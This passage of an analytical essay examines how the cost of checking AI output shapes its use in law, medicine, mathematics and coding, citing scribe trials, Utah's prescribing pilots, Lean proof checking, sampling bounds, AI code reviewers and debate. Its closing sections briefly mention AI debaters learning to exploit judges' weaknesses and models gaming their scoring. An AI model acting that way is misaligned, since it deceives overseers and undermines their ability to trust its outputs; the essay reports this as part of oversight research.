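*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* argues that lawyers still check AI-written briefs because the penalties for not checking cost more than the checking does. The usual fine may be too small to make that true. If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and each citation takes ten minutes to check, checking 20 citations costs $1,000. At the lowest error rate that Liu and colleagues measured, skipping the check leads to an expected fine of about $660, even if somebody always catches an invented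 case and the fine is always $3,000. At GPT-5.1's error rate, the expected fine is about $2,200 under the same assumptions, and checking saves money if the chance of being caught is above 45%.

Lawyers risk much more than a fine. They can also lose the case, the client and the right to practise for a time. Those who bill by the hour may also be able to charge the client for checking, which makes it cheaper for them. But Liu and colleagues found court records in which lawyers said they had not checked because they lacked time. The growing number of cases doesn't prove that lawyers check less than before, because many more of them now use AI.

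Some evidence suggests that the need for checking still affects which tasks lawyers give to AI. Above the Law's *Lessons From The ABA's Second Report* describes most use as routine, such as correspondence, general research and brainstorming. Law360 found that wrong answers were the most common worry among firm lawyers. Among frequent users at firms, the share who felt positive about AI fell from 73% to 51% in a year, and one firm's innovation chief suggested that complex work was taking lawyers more effort than they had expected. Confidentiality, habit or the limits of the tools could explain these findings equally well.

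Lawyers also face pressure to use AI. Norton Rose Fulbright's managing partner told Bloomberg that most clients expect its lawyers to use it, and a British legal taskforce has warned that lawyers could become liable for refusing to, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. At Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, another large firm, the lawyers were eager, but the firm's limited capacity to vet tools, train people and set rules slowed adoption.

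People without a lawyer have the hardest time checking AI's answers and the fewest alternatives to using it. They rarely have access to a commercial legal database, and often can't realistically do the work by hand. Low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems, according to a survey that Williams cites. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 accounts that people posted on Reddit of using AI for legal problems. A minority described checking the advice, for example by asking a second AI model or other users. Most didn't mention checking, though some may have done it.

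Courts also tend to treat people who represent themselves more gently than lawyers. Among 45 entries in Charlotin's database from late April and early May 2026, 9 of the 18 involving lawyers recorded a sum of money, and none of the 27 involving self-represented people did. Most of those 27 ended in a warning or had no recorded penalty, but some people lost the argument they had tried to make. Someone who would otherwise have no help may reasonably accept more errors than a law firm would, but the judge and the other side still have to check what they file.

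## Medicine: notes first, diagnosis under supervision, autonomy in small steps

Doctors can check some AI output in a minute, but other output takes years to check. A doctor can compare an AI-written note about a visit with their own memory of it. An answer about the medical literature takes longer to check, because the doctor has to open the cited papers. To check an AI's reading of a scan, a radiologist has to read the scan themselves. A second doctor can say whether a treatment decision looks reasonable, but only the patient's later health can show whether it was right.

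If the effort of checking decides where AI is used, AI should spread through medicine in roughly this order: notes, then supervised diagnosis, then gradual autonomy. The survey by Bick and colleagues found very little use of AI for prescribing, which fits this prediction, but licensing rules and the risk of lawsuits could also explain it.

### Notes that the doctor can compare with memory

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the medical record. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it. HIT Consultant (2026) reports 79% adoption but doesn't explain what the figure measures. The studies that measured actual use found much less.

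*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 physicians in 14 specialties. For two months, a third of them had Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third had Nabla, and the rest worked as usual. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those with DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference that could be due to chance.

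These averages include visits in which physicians didn't use the scribe. They used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. If all of Nabla's saving came from the visits where physicians used it, it cut the time for those notes by about a third. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a similar reduction of 28%, or 73 seconds per visit, but it compared existing records instead of assigning the scribe at random.

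In a second randomised trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, 66 clinicians received an AI scribe in three waves over 24 weeks. Rethinking Clinical Trials reports that burnout fell by 20% and that clinicians spent about 21 minutes less on notes. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives the time saving as per day and reports no loss of note quality.

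The largest study, which wasn't randomised, followed 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe. It found that they saved 16 minutes of documentation in an eight-hour day, about 3% of the day, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. Among clinicians whose level of use was known, 43% used the scribe for at least half of their notes.

These savings are small for a product whose output is easy to check. A doctor who saves 21 minutes over 20 patients gains about a minute per note, and an extra minute of careful rereading would cancel that gain. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a study of simulated visits, documentation time fell by 69%, but the visits as a whole were not significantly shorter, and providers spent extra time reviewing and editing the drafts.

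Some mistakes are easier to see than others. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes drafts in which the stomach drug pantoprazole became the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol became a statement that the patient was having no fun. Any doctor reading these drafts will notice the errors. Another draft included advice to continue chemotherapy, although the patient had only described their history of cancer. A doctor might write such a sentence, so a tired reader could miss the mistake.

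Omissions from an AI-written note are probably harder to catch than errors in what it includes, because nothing on the page contradicts the doctor's memory. Memory also fades, so a doctor who signs twenty notes in the evening can't check the first one as well as the last. In the randomised trial of the AI scribes DAX and Nabla, physicians said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, 28 of 33 comments about accuracy were negative.

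Time logs can't show how well doctors catch these errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians rated 356 of 7,545 notes for omissions, inventions, bias and material that didn't belong there. The pilot also used the vendor's figures on how much of each draft physicians changed. A low figure could mean that the drafts were good or that physicians didn't read them closely.

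Saving time may not be the main reason doctors use scribes. DAX users saved no significant time, yet they reported a lower workload and less exhaustion than the control group. The trial's report says these secondary findings need confirmation, but they resemble reports from some of METR's programmers that AI made slower work feel easier. The low rate of use is harder to explain by the effort of checking, because these notes are close to the easiest medical output to check and physicians still wrote most of them without AI. Habit, short visits and patients who object to a recording are plausible reasons.

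### One long trial, then every later scan

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each scan. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which scans need the second reader. It randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. For half the women, two radiologists read every scan without AI. For the other half, AI sent some scans to one radiologist and some to two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

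*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) presents the full results in The Lancet. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 1.5% of women without cancer had false alarms. An earlier analysis had found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Double reading of 100 scans takes 200 readings, so a 44% cut leaves 112, which means a second radiologist read only about 12 of every 100 scans.

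The researchers had to wait for missed cancers to appear before they could count them. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years after the last one. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026), or about 82 and 93 women. The 12% difference could be due to chance, because by a rough calculation the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial did show that AI was not meaningfully worse, which is what it was designed to test.

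The published rates imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it. Adding the interval cancers gives about 420 and 355, although the two groups were almost the same size. Some of the AI group's 65 extra cancers would probably have been found after the trial's follow-up ended, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those raises the detection figure without helping the patient. Only a much longer follow-up could distinguish the two kinds.

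Checking the system once therefore took nearly five years, from the first woman's enrolment to the published count of missed cancers. The workload result was available in 2023 because readings can be counted without waiting. The trial also had to be large because interval cancers are rare. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction in them, it would have needed nearly 600,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as it had.

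However, the cost of a trial doesn't grow with the number of scans, whereas a second radiologist has to be paid for each one. If a trial costs $20 million and the software then sorts 10 million scans, the trial adds $2 to the cost of each. In a programme that screens a million women a year, the 44% cut would save about 880,000 readings annually.

Like sampling in document review, a trial of this kind gives an error rate but can't identify individual mistakes. Its result also applies only to the software used with at least one radiologist per scan. It doesn't show whether the software could read scans alone, or how years of relying on it would affect radiologists' skill.

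Trial results also may not hold for new software versions or new hospitals. The trial used version 1.7.0 of the Transpara software, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). If a supplier updates its software every year, the tested version will be several releases old when the results arrive. A hospital can test a new version in days on old scans with known outcomes, but this is a weaker check because it doesn't show how radiologists will respond to the new version's advice.

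The Swedish result looks better than that of the experiment described earlier, in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' diagnoses on average. One possible reason is that, besides making predictions, the Swedish software determined how much human attention each scan received. Radiologists couldn't cancel that benefit by distrusting the predictions.

### Why hospitals still hire radiologists

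In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that radiologists' average salary reached $571,000 in 2025 and that demand for them is growing fast. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Deena Mousa's September 2025 article in Works in Progress, reports that AI models had beaten radiologists on benchmark tests since 2017 and that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 radiology models. Only 48% of radiologists used AI at all.

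If a radiologist has to examine the whole image to know whether the AI read it correctly, checking takes as long as reading the image, so using the AI saves no time even if it is always right. Radiologist Andrew Moriarity told Issue Number One (2026) that medical AI resembles the early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as a normal car.

That explains why AI saves radiologists little time, but their continued employment has simpler causes. According to Mousa's article, they spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest goes mostly to talking with patients, teaching and administration. If AI read all the images and nobody checked it, a department with the same workload would need about a third fewer radiologists, but 56% growth in that workload would bring all the jobs back. Saving 44% of reading time, as in Sweden, would free only about 16% of a radiologist's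 working time.

Demand for radiologists is growing as populations age and doctors order more scans. Jack Karsten, a research fellow at Georgetown University, argues in GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* that AI adds to this demand by increasing the work radiologists can do. This suggests that radiologists would still have jobs even if checking AI took no effort.

The low use of AI tools is a better test of the thesis than employment, but it too has several possible causes. According to Mousa's article, models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when they are used at a different hospital. This is primarily a failure of capability, but it also raises the cost of checking, because a hospital has to pay for its own test instead of simply relying on another hospital's.

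Regulation, liability and payment can keep a radiologist on every scan, however reliable the AI is. If the law requires a doctor's signature, a hospital can't drop the doctor even if the AI performs perfectly in a trial. If a court would blame the hospital more for a machine's mistake than for a doctor's, the hospital has a reason to keep the doctor. Where an insurer pays for a doctor's reading but not for a machine's, replacing the doctor means losing the fee. These obstacles would remain even if checking the AI took no time or money, although better evidence might persuade lawmakers and insurers to remove them.

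The Swedish screening trial avoids part of this problem. It removed the second reader from most scans and left one radiologist responsible for each, so the hospitals could save labour without handing a diagnosis to a machine. This suggests that the effect of easier checking is likely to show up in tasks where a hospital can reduce human work without changing who is responsible. Whether to keep the last human reader depends much more on law and payment than on how easy the checking is.

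### Utah lets AI prescribe, one stage at a time

Utah has gone further by temporarily setting aside some of its licensing rules. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession can together relax a rule for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the purpose is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

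The first such pilot in medicine lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. The system then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI writes initial prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Its app analyses photographs of the patient's face, scores the severity of the acne and chooses a treatment. It can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

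Both companies start with full physician review and then reduce it. The stages come from the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the office's FAQ and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | About 190, for common and chronic conditions | A short list of skin treatments |
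| Physicians approve every prescription beforehand | First 250 patients in the original agreement | First 100 patients, two physicians each |
| Physicians review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 or so |
| Physicians review a sample | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% a month |

Accounts of Nolla's schedule differ slightly. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, says the second stage ends with the 500th prescription rather than running for another 500. According to the state's FAQ, an AI of this kind can leave the first stage only if it agrees with the physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never misses a rule that should have stopped it, so that stage could continue past the first 100 patients.

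Nolla's AI, which diagnoses patients, needs fewer supervised cases than Doctronic's, which only renews existing prescriptions. Part of the reason may be that mistakes with acne creams do less harm and show sooner. Nolla's patients check in every week and can see whether their skin is improving. The drugs in Doctronic's agreement include apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and an error with it could cause a stroke or a serious bleed.

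The supervised stages can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If physicians review 100 prescriptions and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 250 prescriptions with no errors, it could be as high as 1.2%, and after 1,250, about 0.24%. Nolla's chief medical advisor told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. Those tests could have exposed rarer errors if someone knew the right answer in each case.

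Utah has since lengthened Doctronic's first stage, so each group of medicines must now reach 250 supervised prescriptions before it can move on. If the groups match the classes in the published drug list, of which there are at least nine, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250. One-off validation requires this extra review when results for blood pressure drugs are weak evidence about antidepressants.

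Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the pilot's first five months of results, which come from Doctronic's own physicians. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

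Some of the remaining disagreement reflects differences among physicians, not the AI. According to slides from the State of Utah, state officials told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. Agreement is therefore an imprecise measure of the AI's performance. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that a third company, Legion Health, must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 psychiatric renewals and 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic would have missed the first threshold even with the more generous figure of 97%. A flawless system could also fail if physicians agree with each other less often than the threshold requires.

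Physician agreement also doesn't show that the patient will benefit, because a physician who approves a renewal is judging whether it looks right at the time. In its early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of AI Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, since most outcome measures were due in later stages.

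In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That answers the immediate safety concern, but it doesn't show whether the later stages will be safe once most of that review ends.

Responsibility for mistakes is only partly settled. Each prescription carries a physician's name, and the companies must have insurance or enough money to cover claims. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts haven't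 yet decided whether the company behind such an AI is responsible in the way a signing doctor is.

The pilots help separate the effect of licensing law from the effect of the effort that checking takes, which most evidence from medicine can't do. Companies entered soon after Utah offered to relax its licensing rules, so those rules had been a barrier. But seven months into its pilot, Doctronic was still in the first stage, with a physician approving every renewal. By then the obstacle was a lack of evidence that the system could work safely without review, and gathering that evidence took physicians' time. Regulation was still partly responsible for the delay, because the state chose how much evidence to require. A company free to set its own rules might have stopped checking sooner.

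The office says it is less willing to test a use of AI when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. That rule depends more on how bad an error would be than on how hard it is to find, so it would keep AI away from emergency care even if a physician could check each decision in seconds.

Even in the final stage, physicians will look at about a third of all requests if the system keeps passing on 28% of them and physicians also review 5% to 10% of the renewals it approves. The easiest way to reduce that share is to make the system less cautious. Physicians judged 31% of its clinical escalations unnecessary, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune it to approve more. Each case that no longer goes to a physician saves money, but after the first two stages at least nine in ten of those approvals will go out without any physician reading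 them.

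## Ways of making checks cheaper, and how far each can be trusted

Physicians in Utah's prescribing pilots save time by checking fewer prescriptions as the pilots go on. Another way to save time is to have a machine check every output. Proof checkers are the most reliable machines for this, but they work only for claims that someone can state in formal logic.

### How a machine checks a proof

Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians, is also a programming language, and the author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then rejects the proof unless every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Readers who trust the kernel don't have to trust the author, so they can trust a proof by an AI as much as one by a person.

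Formal proofs used to take far too long to write for everyday use. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That proof has 13 million lines, 26 times as many as the Kepler proof.

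On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines, so reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without a break. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct within a day.

### A person still has to read the statement

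A proof checker confirms that the code proves some statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the statement true but easier to prove than the intended one would be more dangerous, because Lean could then accept the proof too.

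In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

Reading the statement can be quick or slow. It was quick for the Riemann hypothesis because Loeffler and Stoll had already published a formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and experts had vetted it as part of Lean's main library, Mathlib. Volunteers only had to use two independent comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved that version. For another recent result, the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone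 who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

### Bugs in the checker

Lean's kernel is software too and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. It was invalid, but it passed both the kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in the kernel and one in a week-old version of nanoda. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report.

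Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, used the case to question whether second checkers are worth having, and knew of no instance where one had caught an error the first had missed. De Moura's account, published two days later, gives some reason to keep them, because an AI specialised in security had found further bugs in the kernel and nanoda caught them all.

A more thorough remedy is to prove that the checker itself is sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under close human supervision. It checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. A bug in the compiler could still cause a wrong verdict, so the developers also made a version in a second programming language, and the Riemann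 proof passed both versions.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human being understands the proof or can take responsibility for it. Checking the proof in Lean can't resolve that objection, because Lean shows that a theorem is true without explaining why. This matters little to someone who only wants to use the theorem, but a mathematician who wants the ideas behind it still has to work them out.

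### Did mathematicians use AI more once checking was cheap?

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes using AI to verify research papers in Lean and gives instructions for any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model. A Lean check makes experts quicker to accept AI's results. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that an AI proof of a problem Yuen had left open in 2016 was correct before studying it. The paper also mentions a reported Lean version of the proof.

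But the advances that made AI good at writing formal proofs also made it good at finding new ones, so the change could be due to greater capability as well as easier checking. Lean was also already spreading, and people had installed its editing software more than 100,000 times by September 2025, according to Lean FRO, which develops Lean. And making a check easy doesn't guarantee that anyone will run it. Around 55% of OpenAI's 722 papers came without any Lean code, and three of those have since been retracted because of a sign error.

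Outside mathematics, proof checkers mainly help with code. Lean began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). In law and medicine, a proof could show that software never miscalculates a deadline or exceeds a dose limit, but not that a precedent supports an argument or that a patient needs the drug.

### Tests and specifications written before the work

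Most work has no complete formal statement, but people can still write down some requirements before the AI starts. Writing them first matters because an AI that misunderstands a task and then writes both the program and its tests may repeat the misunderstanding in the tests. The formal version of the Riemann hypothesis was more trustworthy because it was published more than a year before the proof and so couldn't have been adapted to fit it.

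Requirements are easy to leave incomplete. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts dates and requires only that the result be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the programmer also has to require that the result contain the same dates as the input. METR's maintainers rejected many AI-written changes that had passed all their tests, partly because nobody had written tests for qualities such as readability.

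Writing checks in advance for software to run helps most in coding. A law firm can list the clauses a contract must contain before AI drafts it, and a clinic can set rules for who must not receive a drug, as Nolla's acne pilot does. Software can check these rules on every output, but they cover only part of what makes a contract or prescription good. Software tests were already common before AI could write code, so programmers' fast adoption of AI isn't evidence that making checks cheaper increases AI use.

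### What a clean sample proves

When no machine can check every output, a person can check a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of all outputs is faulty. The chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs contain no fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

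*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If the error rate were higher than this, a sample with no errors would turn up less than 5% of the time.

| Outputs checked, with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate | Time at 10 minutes per check |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 hours |

The bound doesn't depend on the total number of outputs, so the checking time per output falls as the total grows. Fifty hours of checking spread over a million outputs is less than a fifth of a second each. The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every fault. If the reviewer catches only 80% of them, finding no faults in 300 outputs shows only that the error rate is below about 1.25%.

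A sample that contains errors gives a range for the error rate of the whole set. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a collection of known software bugs for testing AI reviewers and checked 40 of the entries by hand. They judged 37 valid, so between about 3% and 20% of the whole collection could be invalid.

Sampling fails when errors are rare and disastrous. Suppose one output in 10,000 causes a loss of $10 million. The average loss is $1,000 per output, which could easily exceed what the AI saves. Yet a sample of 300 would contain no such error 97% of the time. Ruling out an error rate above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 checks with no errors found, and a disastrous error might well occur before a reviewer finished them.

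Sampling also fails when the system or its work changes. A new version of the model needs a new sample. Even the same version can become less reliable if it receives harder cases. Suppose it errs on 0.1% of routine cases and 5% of unusual ones. If a tenth of the cases are unusual, the overall error rate is 0.59%. If half are, it rises to 2.55%.

Sampling helps most in law and medicine, as in court-approved document review and the later stages of Utah's pilots. It helps less in coding, where tests can easily check every output. Utah's pilots don't show that easier checking alone increases use, because the state relaxed its licensing rules at the same time.

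### Output that is easier to check

An AI system can also save reviewers time by showing where to look. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each of a brief's 20 citations, and a link to the exact passage cuts that to seven, the lawyer saves an hour. Doctors who ask AI about the medical literature can save time in the same way. But links don't help reviewers find a case or study that the AI left out.

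Breaking work into small steps helps if each error lies within one step. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, AI reviewers missed more bugs in large, varied code changes, which suggests smaller changes are easier to check. They also missed more bugs that depended on code elsewhere in the project, and splitting a change into pieces could make those harder to see. Similarly, two clauses in a contract may each look fine but contradict each other.

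An AI's stated confidence helps reviewers decide what to check only if it is lower when the AI is wrong. In Ahuja's tests on financial documents, confidence was only weakly related to correctness, but reviewers could still stop after checking about half of the items. A firm can test this on its own work by comparing the AI's confidence on outputs that later proved right with its confidence on those that proved wrong. Nobody has run the kind of randomised experiment that would show whether firms use AI more once its output is easier to check.

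### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every output in full and is much cheaper than an expert. How many errors it catches depends heavily on the set-up. Yang and colleagues gave AI agents 1,000 code changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The agents could explore the whole project and run code. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. Five months earlier, the figure for Opus 4.6 was 47.7%.

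By contrast, the best systems in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) caught only about a third of known defects. Two of the three set-ups couldn't run code or use tools, which may explain part of the difference. Helpful comments were also a poor sign of thorough review. Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the defects.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers, because people reading code often miss deep logical errors and can't keep up with AI's output. Yang and colleagues found some support for this. The best agent caught 64.2% of the bugs that human review had missed and people had found only after the code was merged. But replacing human reviewers would also let through some bugs they now catch, since the same agent missed about a fifth of the bugs reviewers had caught before merging, and agents did considerably worse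 on a large company's private code.

AI reviewers also raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge correct code to be faulty. Investigating these false alarms takes up part of the time the reviewer was supposed to save. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviews led expert programmers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

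Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared GitHub pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on with those that only people had commented on. Projects merged 45% of the first group and 68% of the second. They attribute the gap partly to noisy AI comments, but some pull requests may have drawn no human comments because nobody wanted the change.

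Better instructions can improve an AI reviewer cheaply. In Yang and colleagues' tests, telling the agent to explore further raised bug detection by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. Using several agents together raised it by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

So far, AI review has helped most in coding. In law, AI can search a brief for false citations, but Liu and colleagues' tests show that it still misses some and raises false alarms. AI review can help less in medicine when the check depends on examining the patient or knowing their later health. Firms have rapidly increased AI review of code as AI has written more of it, but this doesn't show that easier review led them to use AI to write more code. They may have had to automate review to keep up with the growing amount of code.

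### When two reviewers make the same mistake

A second AI reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of errors. If the second catches half of what the first misses, 10% get through. If they always miss the same errors, the second adds nothing and 20% still get through.

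*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often different models make the same mistake, using answers from over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models from different companies. As models get more accurate, their remaining mistakes may therefore overlap more.

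The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of errors that a second model would miss. Suppose the second model answers each question itself and rejects any answer that differs from its own. If it also gets half of the questions the first model failed wrong, it will approve 30% of the first model's wrong answers. If the models' mistakes were random, it would approve about 17%.

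Taking a vote among many models isn't a reliable way to check answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't reliably pick out the correct answer.

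A different model can still be a useful second reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written them found 42.7% of the errors. When GPT-5.4, a model from another company, did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from mixing models. The study is also small, and Song had to discard some records of uncertain origin.

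A firm that wants to rely on two AI reviewers should plant errors in its own documents and count how many both miss, because the reviewers' separate detection rates don't show how often they miss the same errors.

### Debate and critique

These methods become harder to apply when the AI knows more than anyone available to check it, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides which is right. A simpler version has one AI criticise another's answer. Both rely on flaws being easier to confirm than to find, as Christiano hoped in the exchange with Wentworth.

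*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words, so the debate took only a few minutes to read.

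Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one of the statements didn't help. The starting figure was below 50% because the experiment, by design, included many people with mistaken beliefs. Random guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is far too low for work where errors matter. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Judges who were very confident after the debate were more often right, which could help a firm decide which cases need an expert.

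An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), used claims about COVID-19. Debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser slightly reduced it. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, AI judges gained little from debate in most settings. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than the human participants. If AI judges can't reliably benefit from debate, people still have to read the arguments, which limits how much can be reviewed.

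People may also defer to an AI because they believe it knows more than they do. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that this makes oversight ineffective when the AI is wrong. Debate offers some protection, because the judge always sees someone disagree. But the side defending the false answer may be more persuasive, and Carro and colleagues cite research in which AI debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses during training.

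Debate may also help train AI, even if few people use it to check finished work. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker judge scores a stronger model's answers after seeing a critic's arguments, and those scores can serve as rewards in training. Carro and colleagues cite the first evidence that this kind of training reduces a model's tendency to game its scoring. Such training would make faults less common, but it wouldn't make any single output easier to check.

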